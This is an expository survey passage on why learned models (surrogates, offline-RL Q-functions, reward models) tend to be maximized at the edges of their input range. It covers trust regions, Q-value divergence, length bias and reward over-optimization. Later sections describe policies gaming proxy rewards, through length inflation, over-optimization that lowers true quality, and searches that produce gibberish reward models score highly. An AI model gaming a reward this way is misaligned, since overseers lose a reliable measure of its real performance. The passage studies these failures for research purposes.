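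Shi and colleagues add that solutions commonly fall at the extremes of the feasible region (the set of inputs that satisfy all the constraints), citing *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021). The remark covers learned models in general, so it is only weak evidence about ReLU networks. For linear regression it follows from the theorem about corners, but a random forest is constant over whole boxes of inputs, so its maximizers fill at least one such box.

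No one seems to have published a count of how often the maximizers of trained networks have inputs at their limits. A useful count would report the share of inputs exactly at a limit, because when there are many inputs, almost every point is close to a limit in at least one of them. With 100 inputs, a random point has an 87 per cent chance of having at least one input within 1 per cent of its range from a limit. The count would also need to record whether the true optimum is at a limit.

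Whether a solution at a limit is suspicious depends on where the true optimum lies. In the fuel-production problem that Plate and colleagues study, one network describes a reactor that turns carbon dioxide and hydrogen into carbon monoxide. The reaction absorbs heat, so the highest allowed temperature probably gives the most carbon monoxide, and a solution there would be plausible. A second network describes the step that produces kerosene. Higher temperatures in that step favour lighter gases and lower temperatures favour diesel and waxes, so the best temperature for kerosene may well lie between the limits, and a solution at a limit would be suspicious.

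### Keeping the search inside the convex hull

Yang and colleagues fixed the engine problem by requiring the inputs to stay in the convex hull of the training data. The resulting solutions resembled the recorded driving data, and the negative emissions disappeared. Shi and colleagues write the requirement as a set of linear constraints. If the training inputs are x₁ to x_q, the chosen input x must satisfy

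x = Σ wⱼxⱼ, with Σ wⱼ = 1 and every wⱼ ≥ 0

The weights wⱼ are extra variables that the solver chooses along with x. Because the constraints are linear, they fit directly into the mixed-integer program.

Restricting the search to the hull also solves the problem of an input that never varies. If u equals c in every training example, it equals c in every weighted average of them, so the arbitrary slope in u can't affect the search. The same is true of any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in the data, such as the difference between two measurements that always rise and fall by the same amount. Limits on single inputs would still let such a combination vary.

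However, the vertex argument also applies to the hull. If the score is affine over the whole hull, at least one training example maximizes it. With data between 0 and 2, the hull is that interval, and both A and B have their maximum at x = 2. The hull constraint therefore doesn't make edge solutions less likely, but it moves them from the edge of the box, where a network may have no data, to the edge of the data, where its predictions have more support.

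With one weight per training example, the method becomes slow on large datasets. Maragno and colleagues reduce the computing time by grouping the data into clusters and by adding examples to the program only as needed. They also let users choose how far to extend the hull beyond the data. They apply the method to planning food aid for the World Food Programme and to choosing chemotherapy treatments. In both cases the best decision may combine known ingredients or drugs in new proportions. The hull allows some of these combinations because it includes every mixture of past decisions.

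If the true optimum lies outside the hull, a search restricted to the hull can't find it. Yang and colleagues suggest alternating between optimizing the surrogate and running the original simulation at the solution, adding each result to the training data. This corrects a false peak once it has been measured. The method requires a true function that can still be evaluated, so it can't be used when only a fixed set of old records remains.

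### Other trust regions

A trust region is any set of inputs where engineers trust a learned model. The convex hull of the data can be too large a trust region. If the data form a ring, for instance, the hull includes the empty space in the middle. Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos (2022), in *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded*, list two alternatives: training a classifier to recognize inputs that resemble the data, and subtracting a penalty that grows with distance from the data.

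One such classifier is the one-class support vector machine, which accepts an input x if

Σ αⱼ exp(−γ|xⱼ − x|²) ≥ ρ

The sum runs over selected training points, and training determines the weights αⱼ and the threshold ρ. As in the radial basis networks described earlier, the sum is close to zero far from all the data, so for any positive ρ the accepted region is bounded even if the original inputs are unbounded.

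Shi and colleagues propose another method, the isolation forest. Its many decision trees each split a random sample of the data repeatedly, at random values of randomly chosen input variables. A point in a sparse area usually ends up alone after a few splits, while a point in a dense area needs many. The search may use only points that pass through more than a set number of splits. Since each final group in a tree occupies a box, a mixed-integer program can represent this rule with linear constraints and binary variables. In the wine example, the rule would tend to exclude high acidity combined with high pH, because few wines have both.

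Shi and colleagues compared trust regions on test problems made from seven benchmark functions, fitting linear regressions, random forests and neural networks to the data. They report that isolation forests gave better solutions than the earlier methods and took less time to compute. With benchmark functions, one can evaluate the true function at every proposed solution, which wasn't possible for the wine. But the result only measures how good the solutions were, and a better solution may lie nearer to the limits or further from them.

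### Gradient search over designs

Some researchers build caution into the learned function instead of restricting the search. Offline design optimization aims to find a better design, such as a protein or a robot body, using only a fixed set of past designs and their measured scores. A simple approach is to train a network to predict the score, then change a good design by gradient steps that raise the prediction. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, try to stop this search from exploiting errors in the network.

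During training, they repeatedly run the search on the current network. Each training design x leads after several gradient steps to a new design x⁺. The loss then combines the usual squared error with a term that lowers the predictions at the new designs and raises them at the old ones:

½ · mean of (f(x) − y)² + α · (mean of f(x⁺) − mean of f(x))

Here y is the measured score, and α sets the strength of the second term. If the network's predictions begin to decrease outside the data, the search no longer goes there, and the second term stops lowering them.

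The effect depends on what the network can represent. Suppose the data are spread evenly along y = x between 0 and 2, and the search always moves one unit to the right. For an affine model with α = 0.1, f(x) = 0.7x + 0.3 minimizes the loss. Its maximum over the box from 0 to 10 is 7.3 instead of 10, but is still at x = 10, and it fits the data less well than y = x does. A ReLU network can add a kink at x = 2 and turn down after it, as A does, which moves the maximizer back to the data without worsening the fit.

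As with the convex hull, this caution is harmful if the best design is far from the data. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) tests for this with a collection of tasks in biology, materials science and robotics. Several tasks leave the highest-scoring designs out of the training data, so a method does well only if it finds designs better than those it was trained on.

In some of these tasks, every valid input is at a limit, so an optimum there doesn't show that the search has gone too far. A network usually receives a DNA sequence as a list of zeros and ones that mark which of the four bases occupies each position. Every valid sequence, including those in the training data, therefore has all its inputs at a limit. The same is true of a facility-planning problem in Tsay's study, where each input records whether to open a facility. For problems like these, one has to check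 how closely the chosen combination of inputs resembles those in the data.

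## Learned value functions and actions at the limit of their range

The closest thing to a count of how often trained networks reach their maximum at a limit of their input range comes from robot control. A robot's action is a short list of numbers, such as the torque at each joint, and each number usually has to lie between −1 and 1. The allowed actions therefore form a box, and two groups of researchers have measured how far out in the box the highest-valued action lies.

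### Fitting a Q-function to recorded actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed set of records, without new trials. Each record holds a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r and the next state s′. Q-learning fits Q(s, a) to the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over every allowed action a′. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this is dangerous offline. The maximum can fall on an action that the records never show in state s′, and if the network overestimates that action, the error enters the target for s and then spreads to earlier states. A robot that could still practise would try the overrated action, receive a low reward and correct the estimate. Offline training never directly reduces errors at unrecorded actions, as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) points out.

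According to *Q-Distribution guided Q-learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the highest estimated Q-value often belongs to an action outside the data. *SMAC* (2026) lists the usual remedies: training the controller to stay close to the recorded actions, keeping unrecorded actions out of the targets, and lowering the predicted values of unrecorded actions.

### How large the maximizing actions are

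*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* gives the most direct measurement, on four datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of offline control tasks. The researchers trained each Q-function with offline SARSA, whose target uses the next recorded action instead of the one with the highest Q-value. They then trained a policy, a second network that maps a state to an action, to maximize the Q-value. The table gives the average norm (length) of the actions over five random seeds, as a share of the largest possible norm.

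| Dataset | Recorded actions | Maximizing actions | Maximizing actions, with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium (one-legged robot) | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| pen-cloned (robot hand turning a pen) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse (four-legged robot in a small maze) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-ultra-diverse (the same robot in a very large maze) | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

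An action has the largest possible norm only if every entry is at a limit, so these figures mean the maximizers are near the corners of the box. For the four-legged robot, which has eight joints, full torque at one joint and none at the others would give a norm of 0.35, and full torque at seven joints would give 0.94.

These figures are averages, so some actions may not be at a limit. The one-legged robot has three joints, and its figure of 0.95 could also arise if one joint received no torque in 27 per cent of states and every other torque was at a limit. The policy also learns by gradient steps, so in some states it may have stopped at a limit even though another action had a higher value.

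Layer normalization bounds the predicted values, but it hardly changed the figures, and the maximizers stayed near the corners. The paper attributes this to linear extrapolation of upward trends at the edge of the data. It adds that the problem can get worse with more action dimensions, because a rise in predicted value along any one of them can move the policy outwards.

### The feedback loop in value learning

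SARSA's targets contain only recorded actions, so the Q-function was trained without maximization, yet the maximizers in the table still reached the corners. Q-learning adds a feedback loop, which a small example can show.

Suppose there is one state, actions run from 0 to 2, the only recorded action is 1, and every reward is zero, so the true value of every action is zero. Let Q(a) = w relu(a), with w = 1 at the start, and let training change only w. Q is highest at action 2, so with γ = 0.99 the target for action 1 is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. Raising Q(1) towards this target raises Q(2) by twice as much, so the target rises by more than Q(1) does and the gap between them grows. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 steps w exceeds 11,000.

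If w starts at −1 instead, the best action is 0, the target is zero, and w moves towards zero. The loop therefore needs a positive slope. It also needs a high enough upper limit on actions, and in this example w grows only if that limit is above 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) had described such a process as a vicious loop. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, worked out when it occurs, using the neural tangent kernel k. Let x be a recorded state and action, and let x* be the next state together with its maximizing action. The gap between target and prediction is

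u = r + γf(x*) − f(x)

A small step with learning rate η changes f(x) by ηu k(x, x) and f(x*) by ηu k(x*, x). The gap therefore changes by

ηu (γk(x*, x) − k(x, x))

If γk(x*, x) is larger than k(x, x), the gap grows and the next step is larger. In the example, k(2, 1) is 2 and k(1, 1) is 1. With many records, the difference γk(x*, x) − k(x, x) becomes a matrix, and training diverges if any of its eigenvalues has a positive real part. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM). In their experiments, a larger γ raised this eigenvalue, and the runs where it was positive diverged.

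ReLU networks are prone to giving extreme actions the highest values because they become linear far from the data. For networks with one hidden layer, Yue and colleagues prove that the neural tangent kernel k(x, λx), which measures how much an update at x changes the output at λx, grows in proportion to λ. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, an update that slightly changed the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. The values of extreme actions therefore tend to rise fastest, and once they are the highest, the training targets depend on them.

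Yue and colleagues found that when Q-values diverged on D4RL tasks, the policy's actions had nearly the largest possible norm, while the actions in the dataset had much smaller norms. The theory assumes that the maximizing actions and the direction of the kernel eventually stabilize. Both did in the experiments, but the researchers say they don't yet understand why.

### Predicting when training fails

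In the one-weight example, w grows exponentially. A network with more layers of weights diverges faster, because k itself grows along with the weights. For plain gradient descent and L layers of weights, Yue and colleagues derive that the gap grows in proportion to

1 / (1 − ct)^(L/(2L − 2))

where t is the number of steps and c is a positive constant. This reaches infinity after a finite number of steps. With two layers the exponent is 1, so the reciprocal of the gap falls to zero in a straight line.

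One test of the formula used a task in which an agent moves around a plane by choosing among eight small steps. All rewards were zero, the data consisted of 100 random pairs of states and actions, and the network had one hidden layer of 200 units. A straight line fitted to training steps 450 to 500 predicted failure at step 605. Training failed at that step, when the network's output and weights stopped being valid numbers. This strongly supports the growth formula, but the task had only eight fixed actions, so it couldn't test whether the maximizing actions move to the limit of their range.

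The Adam optimizer slows the divergence. With Adam, the theory predicts that the size of the weights grows linearly with the number of steps t, and that the Q-values of an L-layer network grow as t^L. On D4RL tasks, the Q-values of a three-layer network grew roughly as t^3.

These experiments removed two common safeguards, the constraints that keep the policy near the data and the slowly updated copy of the network used to compute targets. They are therefore better evidence of how the loop works than of how often it occurs in practice. However, Yue and colleagues also saw Q-values diverge in all the standard offline algorithms they tested when they trained them on only 1 per cent of the data.

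### Normalization and the feedback loop

Yue and colleagues used a two-legged walking task to compare several ways to stop the loop. They then added the normalization methods to a different algorithm, Diffusion Q-learning, and tested them on two large mazes. Maze scores in D4RL run from about 0 for random actions to 100 for reliable success.

| Method | Q-values on the walking task | Score, large-play maze | Score, large-diverse maze |
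|---|---|---|---|
| None | diverged | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Layer normalization | stable | 72.7 | 66.5 |
| Weight normalization | diverged less | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Batch normalization | oscillated | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Dropout | much as with no method | – | – |
| Weight decay | much as with no method | – | – |

Weight normalization separates the length of a weight vector from its direction, and dropout switches off random units during training. Yue and colleagues suggest that batch normalization oscillated because the predictions and targets shared statistics even though their actions came from different distributions.

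Layer normalization worked best because it keeps k(x, x*) below a constant however far x* is from the data. It helped most when data were scarce. With 1 per cent of the data, it raised the total score of CQL, a standard algorithm, from 50 to 300 over nine tasks, but it made little difference with all the data. A stable value function can still reach its maximum on the boundary of the box, as the D4RL norms showed.

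### Lowering the values outside the data

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* introduces PARS, an algorithm designed to make Q-values decline outside the data. It uses layer normalization, multiplies every reward by a large constant, and penalizes high Q-values for actions far outside the allowed range.

The paper introduces reward scaling with a toy problem in which two inputs run from −1 to 1 and the target is a constant c times the distance from the centre. The training data cover only a disc of radius 0.5. Without layer normalization, the outputs of a three-layer ReLU network rose steeply outside the disc. With layer normalization, they rose less but still exceeded the values inside. When c increased from 1 to 100, the outer values dropped relative to the inner ones.

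The paper calls the rise in predicted values without normalization catastrophic overestimation, but the target formula also rises, from 0.5c at the edge of the disc to 1.41c at the corners of the square. If the formula also holds outside the disc, a network that continues the trend is right, and normalization makes it less accurate. The experiment shows how to keep the network's maximizer near the data, but doesn't show that the target's maximum is there.

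Reward scaling works because a network's outputs start near zero and training raises them towards positive targets. With layer normalization and larger targets, a small change in the input has to produce a large change in the output, so the network learns to distinguish inputs more finely. Updates inside the disc then have less effect on the values outside it, which stay nearer to zero. In three maze datasets, the share of hidden units that stayed inactive fell from 91–94 per cent at c = 1 to 54–58 per cent at c = 100.

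The paper acknowledges that this approach depends on positive targets. If a robot loses one point per step and γ = 0.99, its values can be close to −100, and an unrecorded action whose value stays near zero will look like the best choice. The paper suggests shifting the rewards to make them positive overall.

The penalty applies to actions between 100 and 2,000 times as large as the allowed limits. It pulls their Q-values towards the lowest possible value, r_min / (1 − γ) times the reward scale, where r_min is the lowest reward. Penalizing only actions this far outside the range keeps the penalty from distorting values inside it. For example, a straight line that falls from 100 at the limit to 0 at 1,000 times the limit drops by only 0.1 per unit, but its slope is still negative.

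The published code penalizes only actions in which every entry lies outside its range, so it does not directly penalize directions in which only one joint's torque grows. The network's output could still rise in those directions, just as D, discussed earlier, rises in some directions and falls in others.

The researchers tested PARS on 28 D4RL datasets with five seeds each. They tested it first after offline training alone and then, on most of the datasets, after another 300,000 steps of online training. The table compares PARS's average scores with the best average among the earlier algorithms they tested.

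| Tasks | PARS, offline | Best earlier, offline | PARS, after practice | Best earlier, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 81.6 | 60.6 | 95.2 | 78.4 |
| Robot hand | 79.9 | 75.0 | 113.2 | 102.5 |
| Running and hopping | 77.3 | 76.3 | 111.6 | 96.4 |

The offline gain is large only in the mazes. It doesn't depend much on tuning, since a single group of settings for all eight mazes still averages 78.2. The strength of the penalty matters more. In one medium-sized maze, the score was 92.0 at a strength of 0.001, 72.5 at 0.0001 and 40.5 at 1. In tests that removed the parts of PARS one at a time, layer normalization with a large reward scale accounted for much of the gain. The penalty also helped, but less at larger reward scales.

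Higher scores don't prove that PARS moved the maximizers inwards. The researchers also added reward scaling with layer normalization to IQL, an algorithm that never evaluates unrecorded actions during training, and its score rose from 45.4 to 60.4 in one large maze and from 13.3 to 36.6 in a very large one. So part of the benefit must come from something other than lower values outside the data, and the researchers suggest better estimates for the recorded actions. They don't report the norms of the actions that PARS chooses.

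### When full force is the best action

An action at the limit may also be correct. Optimal control theory has long studied bang-bang control, in which the best controller always applies full force in one direction or the other. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski et al., 2021) explains when this kind of control is optimal. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, where the action a lies between −1 and 1, and the reward is r(s) minus a penalty on the action. Let q be the future reward gained per unit of action at a given moment. The best action then maximizes qa minus the penalty.

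| Cost of the action | Best action |
|---|---|
| none | 1 if q is positive, −1 if q is negative |
| \|a\| | 1 if q is above 1, −1 if q is below −1, otherwise 0 |
| a² | q/2, or the nearest limit if q/2 is outside the range |

Without a cost, any nonzero q makes full force the best choice. With a quadratic cost, the best action is often inside the range.

Seyde and colleagues trained simulated robots with four learning algorithms. They replaced the usual policies, which can choose any action in the range, with policies that could choose only the minimum or maximum action for each joint. The restricted policies generally performed about as well. The usual policies also tended to choose extreme actions, especially on the finger, walker and quadruped tasks. On a pendulum task with a quadratic cost, however, the usual policy received more reward because it could apply small forces.

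These robots practised during training, so they could have discovered that an extreme action was bad. Extreme actions also help a robot explore, which could have hidden their disadvantages. To check this, the researchers trained restricted policies to imitate fully trained ordinary ones. The imitators did well on every task except the humanoid, which is good evidence that actions near the limits are close to optimal in many standard simulations.

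The objection applies directly to the D4RL measurements. The maze tasks reward only reaching the goal, so they don't penalize forceful actions. The objection also covers Q-functions trained with SARSA, which predict the value of one action followed by the recorded behaviour. If the state responds smoothly and each action a lasts a short time h, the true Q-value is approximately a constant plus hqa, whatever happens afterwards. Even a perfect Q-function would therefore be nearly linear in the action and have its maximum near a corner, so a norm of 0.99 could be correct.

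### Comparing learned and true maximizers

The action norms show where the learned maximizers are, but determining whether the network is wrong requires knowing the true optimum. The recorded actions can't be used in its place, because the hopper-medium records come from a partly trained controller and their average norm of 0.62 is not much larger than the roughly 0.55 that uniformly random actions would give.

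The norm also doesn't show which corner an action is at, because with eight joints the box has 256 corners, all with the same norm. A network that reversed the correct torque at every joint would score as well on this measure as a perfect one.

In a simulator, researchers could start from a recorded state, try many actions, let the original controller continue after each, and compare the best action with the network's maximizer. No one seems to have published this comparison for the D4RL tasks. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022) comes closest, with a simple task in which the reward rises as an agent approaches a goal at one end of a line. The learned Q-values had low errors inside the convex hull of the data and near its boundary, and the paper concludes that deep Q-functions interpolate well but struggle to extrapolate. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull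 and its Neighborhood* (2025) also finds that the error stays limited in a neighbourhood of the hull, but gives no bound for points further out.

Both papers study errors in the Q-function's values, not in the location of its maximum. When the agent is far from the goal, the largest allowed step towards it is probably the best action. The agent could still choose that step even if the network badly overestimated its value.

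Task scores provide indirect evidence that some extreme actions are wrong. Yue and colleagues ran Diffusion Q-learning on a large maze with only a weak constraint to stay near the recorded actions. It performed reasonably well at first, but then its Q-values diverged and its score fell to zero. In their other experiments, diverging Q-values pushed policies to the limits of the action range, so this policy may well have been applying full force in the wrong directions. The SARSA measurements have no matching scores, so it isn't known how well those maximizing actions would work.

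### Reward models without the feedback loop

Reward models normally learn from fixed labels, such as human comparisons, so their own predictions don't become their training targets. Yue and colleagues note that value learning without targets computed from its own predictions is ordinary supervised learning. The runaway growth and the failure at step 605 therefore don't apply to a reward model.

The SARSA results are more relevant because the maximizers moved close to the corners even though the training targets never used the value of an unrecorded action. A reward model with a few continuous inputs could behave the same way if its score is still rising at the edge of the data. But the true Q-value is nearly linear in the action over short time steps, whereas people's preferences about an outcome may peak at a moderate amount. If the data include outcomes on both sides of that peak, the network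 can learn it, as it does when trained on −x². The maximizer of such a reward model would therefore probably be near a corner less often than norms of 0.94 to 0.99 suggest.

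## Reward models for text and images

A chat assistant's answer is a string of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) from a fixed vocabulary, so a search over answers can't move along a ray as a search over a robot's actions can. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many, so at least one must have the highest score.

For very short answers, one can find a reward model's maximum by scoring every possible answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Gemma, including code fragments, emoji and control tokens. In one small Gemma-based model, the top answers were ordinary and sensible. They included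 "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", which scored a little over 4, while "killers" and "massacres" scored about −9.3. However, the ten models ranked the tokens very differently.

Listing every possible answer to find the one with the highest reward is impractical for longer answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion two-token answers, and the number of 2,048-token answers has more than 10,000 digits. A maximum still exists, but a search may stop at another high-scoring answer.

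### An upper bound on text rewards

In reward models for text, a normalization step usually rescales the n features of the last token before the final linear layer. Many current models use RMS normalization. It divides every feature by the root-mean-square of all n features, so that their squares average 1 and the feature vector h has length √n. If the output weights are w, the score is w·h. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

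r = w·h ≤ |w|√n

With n = 4,096, the score is at most 64|w|. Layer normalization gives the same bound, because it also makes the squares of the features average 1. If the normalization step multiplies each feature by a learned number, one can multiply the entries of w by those numbers instead. A learned offset only adds a constant to the score.

The bound would hold even if a search moved the features inside the model along a ray. Suppose the features before normalization are h₀ + tw. As t grows, their direction approaches that of w and the score approaches |w|√n. Unless h₀ already points along w, the score never reaches this value, so, like sigmoid(B), it has no maximizer.

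The bound is also too high to limit a search much. If h pointed in a random direction, the score would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of |w|, so the bound would be 64 standard deviations above the mean. Real features aren't random, though, and perhaps no text scores close to the bound. Training can also raise the bound, because the comparison loss favours wide gaps between scores and therefore larger output weights.

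### Gated units

SwiGLU is a common type of gated unit in language models. For an input x and weight vectors a and b, it computes

swish(a·x) × (b·x), with swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z)

Far along a ray td with a·d positive, the first factor is close to t(a·d) and the second equals t(b·d). Their product is therefore close to t²(a·d)(b·d), which rises quadratically with t if b·d is positive and falls quadratically if b·d is negative. With one input and both weights equal to 1, the output is about 100 at x = 10 and 400 at x = 20. The output of two gated layers in a row can grow as the fourth power of t.

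A network with these gated units isn't piecewise linear, so the argument about a final linear region doesn't apply to it. But where its output rises, it rises faster than a straight line, so a search doesn't have to go as far to get back to the height of an earlier peak. This matters for a reward network that takes raw measurements and has no normalization. In a typical language model, each block normalizes its input before the gated units receive it, so making the features a thousand times as large has almost no effect on those units. The final normalization bounds the score regardless.

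### Answer length and repeated features

Even with a bounded score and a finite set of answers, some quantities can increase until they reach a limit. Length is the clearest example, because if every extra token raises the score, the highest-scoring answer is as long as the cap allows. The number of headings, lists and confident phrases can also grow until the answer has no room for more.

Because the score is bounded, such gains must eventually shrink, but this may happen too late to matter. If |w| = 1 and n = 4,096, the score can range from −64 to 64, so a gain of 0.01 per token could continue for 12,800 tokens, which is longer than most answers.

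Part of the tendency comes from the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the answers annotators choose tend to be longer than the ones they reject, and that RLHF amplifies even a slight skew toward length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in chat models.

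The problem persists in recent systems. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with a standard reinforcement learning method increased its average answer on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Training with a remedy that rescales the rewards gave an average of 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra length wasn't needed to improve the score. The average of 2,343 tokens doesn't show how many answers reached a cap.

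Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct answer, averaging 171 words, and with a wordier version, averaging 477. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at picking the concise correct answer over the incorrect one, but usually preferred the wordy correct answer to the incorrect one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short incorrect answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected it.

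A correlation between length and score can hide this reversal. Skywork-Llama-8B penalized length in the maths test, but its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length on a broader benchmark, where the correlation for the DeBERTa model was 0.61. Longer answers may have been better on that benchmark. Answer quality may also affect the correlations in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which found 0.53 in a standard reward model and 0.47 after its remedy.

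Fein and colleagues reduced several biases by removing a direction p from the features before the output layer. For length, p is the average difference between the features of wordy and concise correct answers, rescaled to length 1. The corrected score is

w·(h − (p·h)p) = w·h − (w·p)(p·h)

With a linear output layer, this is the same as removing p from the output weights. The paper calls such biases approximately linear because one direction in the features captures most of them. This use of "linear" is unrelated to whether a score follows a straight line outside the data.

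When one answer was chosen from 64 candidates for each prompt, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04. It also reduced biases towards confident wording and particular answer positions, but it did not reduce the preference for agreeing with the user without also reducing useful agreement.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, so when engineers suppress one, such as length, optimization shifts to the others. A long answer can also be the correct one, just as a forceful robot action can. The paper cites work in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

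### Over-optimization

A search can raise a learned score while making the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying people to judge every answer, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then searched for answers with high proxy scores and checked the gold scores.

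They searched with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. They measured how far each search moved from the original model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over answers from the new distribution. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

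Simple formulas in d, the square root of this divergence, fitted the gold scores. The constants α and β depend on the search method and the proxy model. Setting each formula's derivative to zero gives the last column.

| Search | Gold score | Value of d at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | e^(α/β − 1) |

In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000 and confirmed it with n up to 60,000, which is good evidence for the formula's shape in this setting. Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the fall in gold score. The gold model is itself a learned reward, so the experiment leaves out errors that arise when labels don't reflect what people want.

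The proxy scores eventually grew roughly linearly with d. This is not linear extrapolation, because d measures how much the distribution of answers has changed, not distance along a ray of inputs. If the scores of sampled answers have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n averages about σ√(2 log n). For large n this is close to 1.4σd, whatever network computes the scores.

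More recent studies find the same decline under other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on medical questions with rubric rewards, which score an answer against a list of written criteria. On a separate medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training score rose to 72 per cent. In a similar test on science questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The training score can't exceed 100 per cent, so over-optimization can occur even when the reward has an upper limit.

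Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods well.

An inaccurate reward doesn't always produce this decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so selecting for the proxy does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who describe conditions under which the true reward rises throughout, falls immediately, or falls and then recovers.

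### Linear extrapolation as an explanation

None of these studies attributes length bias or over-optimization to the linear extrapolation of ReLU networks. Gao and colleagues come closest, with a hypothetical example in which longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to favor length everywhere, even though extra length stops helping beyond some point. A ReLU network makes the same error when it continues a trend past the edge of its data. But they give this only as an illustration and don't trace over-optimization to length or to the shape of the network's output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length, but doesn't connect this to piecewise linearity.

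Selection explains part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A search that raises the proxy score by 2 points then raises the expected gold score by only 1. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the training data. A reward model can fail on such answers without extrapolating linearly.

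For length, bias in the training comparisons is a better-supported explanation, because newer models trained on selected data often have the opposite bias. The DeBERTa model also differs from them in architecture, though, so the data may not account for the whole difference. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* found that reward correlated with length even though the training data had no explicit preference for length, and attributes this to the standard comparison objective, which it says picks up such simple patterns.

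*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, proposes that optimization pushes a language model towards changes that its evaluator does not measure. This is closer to Russell's remark about variables missing from an objective than to a reward that rises in a straight line.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a strong search can produce gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scores far above good answers, while random gibberish scores low. In one setting, the score jumped near the 2,048-token cap instead of growing steadily with length. These results are evidence that high scores occur far from ordinary text and that they don't come from a steady upward trend.

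### Tuning image generators with reward gradients

Images fit the original argument more closely because their inputs are continuous. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, so the possible images form a box. If the reward is a ReLU network, the earlier argument about vertices applies, and any number of the colour values in the image that maximizes the reward may be 0 or 1.

Engineers usually don't search over pixels directly, however. They change the weights of an image generator so that its images score higher. Most generators of this kind are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Let x be the finished image, r(x) its reward and θ the generator's weights. By the chain rule, the gradient is

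(∂r/∂x)(∂x/∂θ)

The first factor gives the change in pixel values that raises the reward fastest, and the second relates changes in the weights to changes in the image. Training can therefore raise the reward only with images that the generator can produce under some setting of its weights.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced a method of this kind, DRaFT, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. They tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on several learned rewards, including HPSv2, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The average HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 before tuning to 0.303 when they computed the gradient through all 50 steps, and to 0.347 when they used only the last step. Gradients through many steps tended to explode. A variant that averages the last-step gradient over several noisy copies of the image reached 0.354.

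Later methods use the same principle, and according to *ImageReFL* (2025), most compute gradients only near the end of generation to save time and memory. In ReFL, an earlier method it describes, the generator stops at a random step, usually one of the last ten of 40, and the gradient passes only through that final step.

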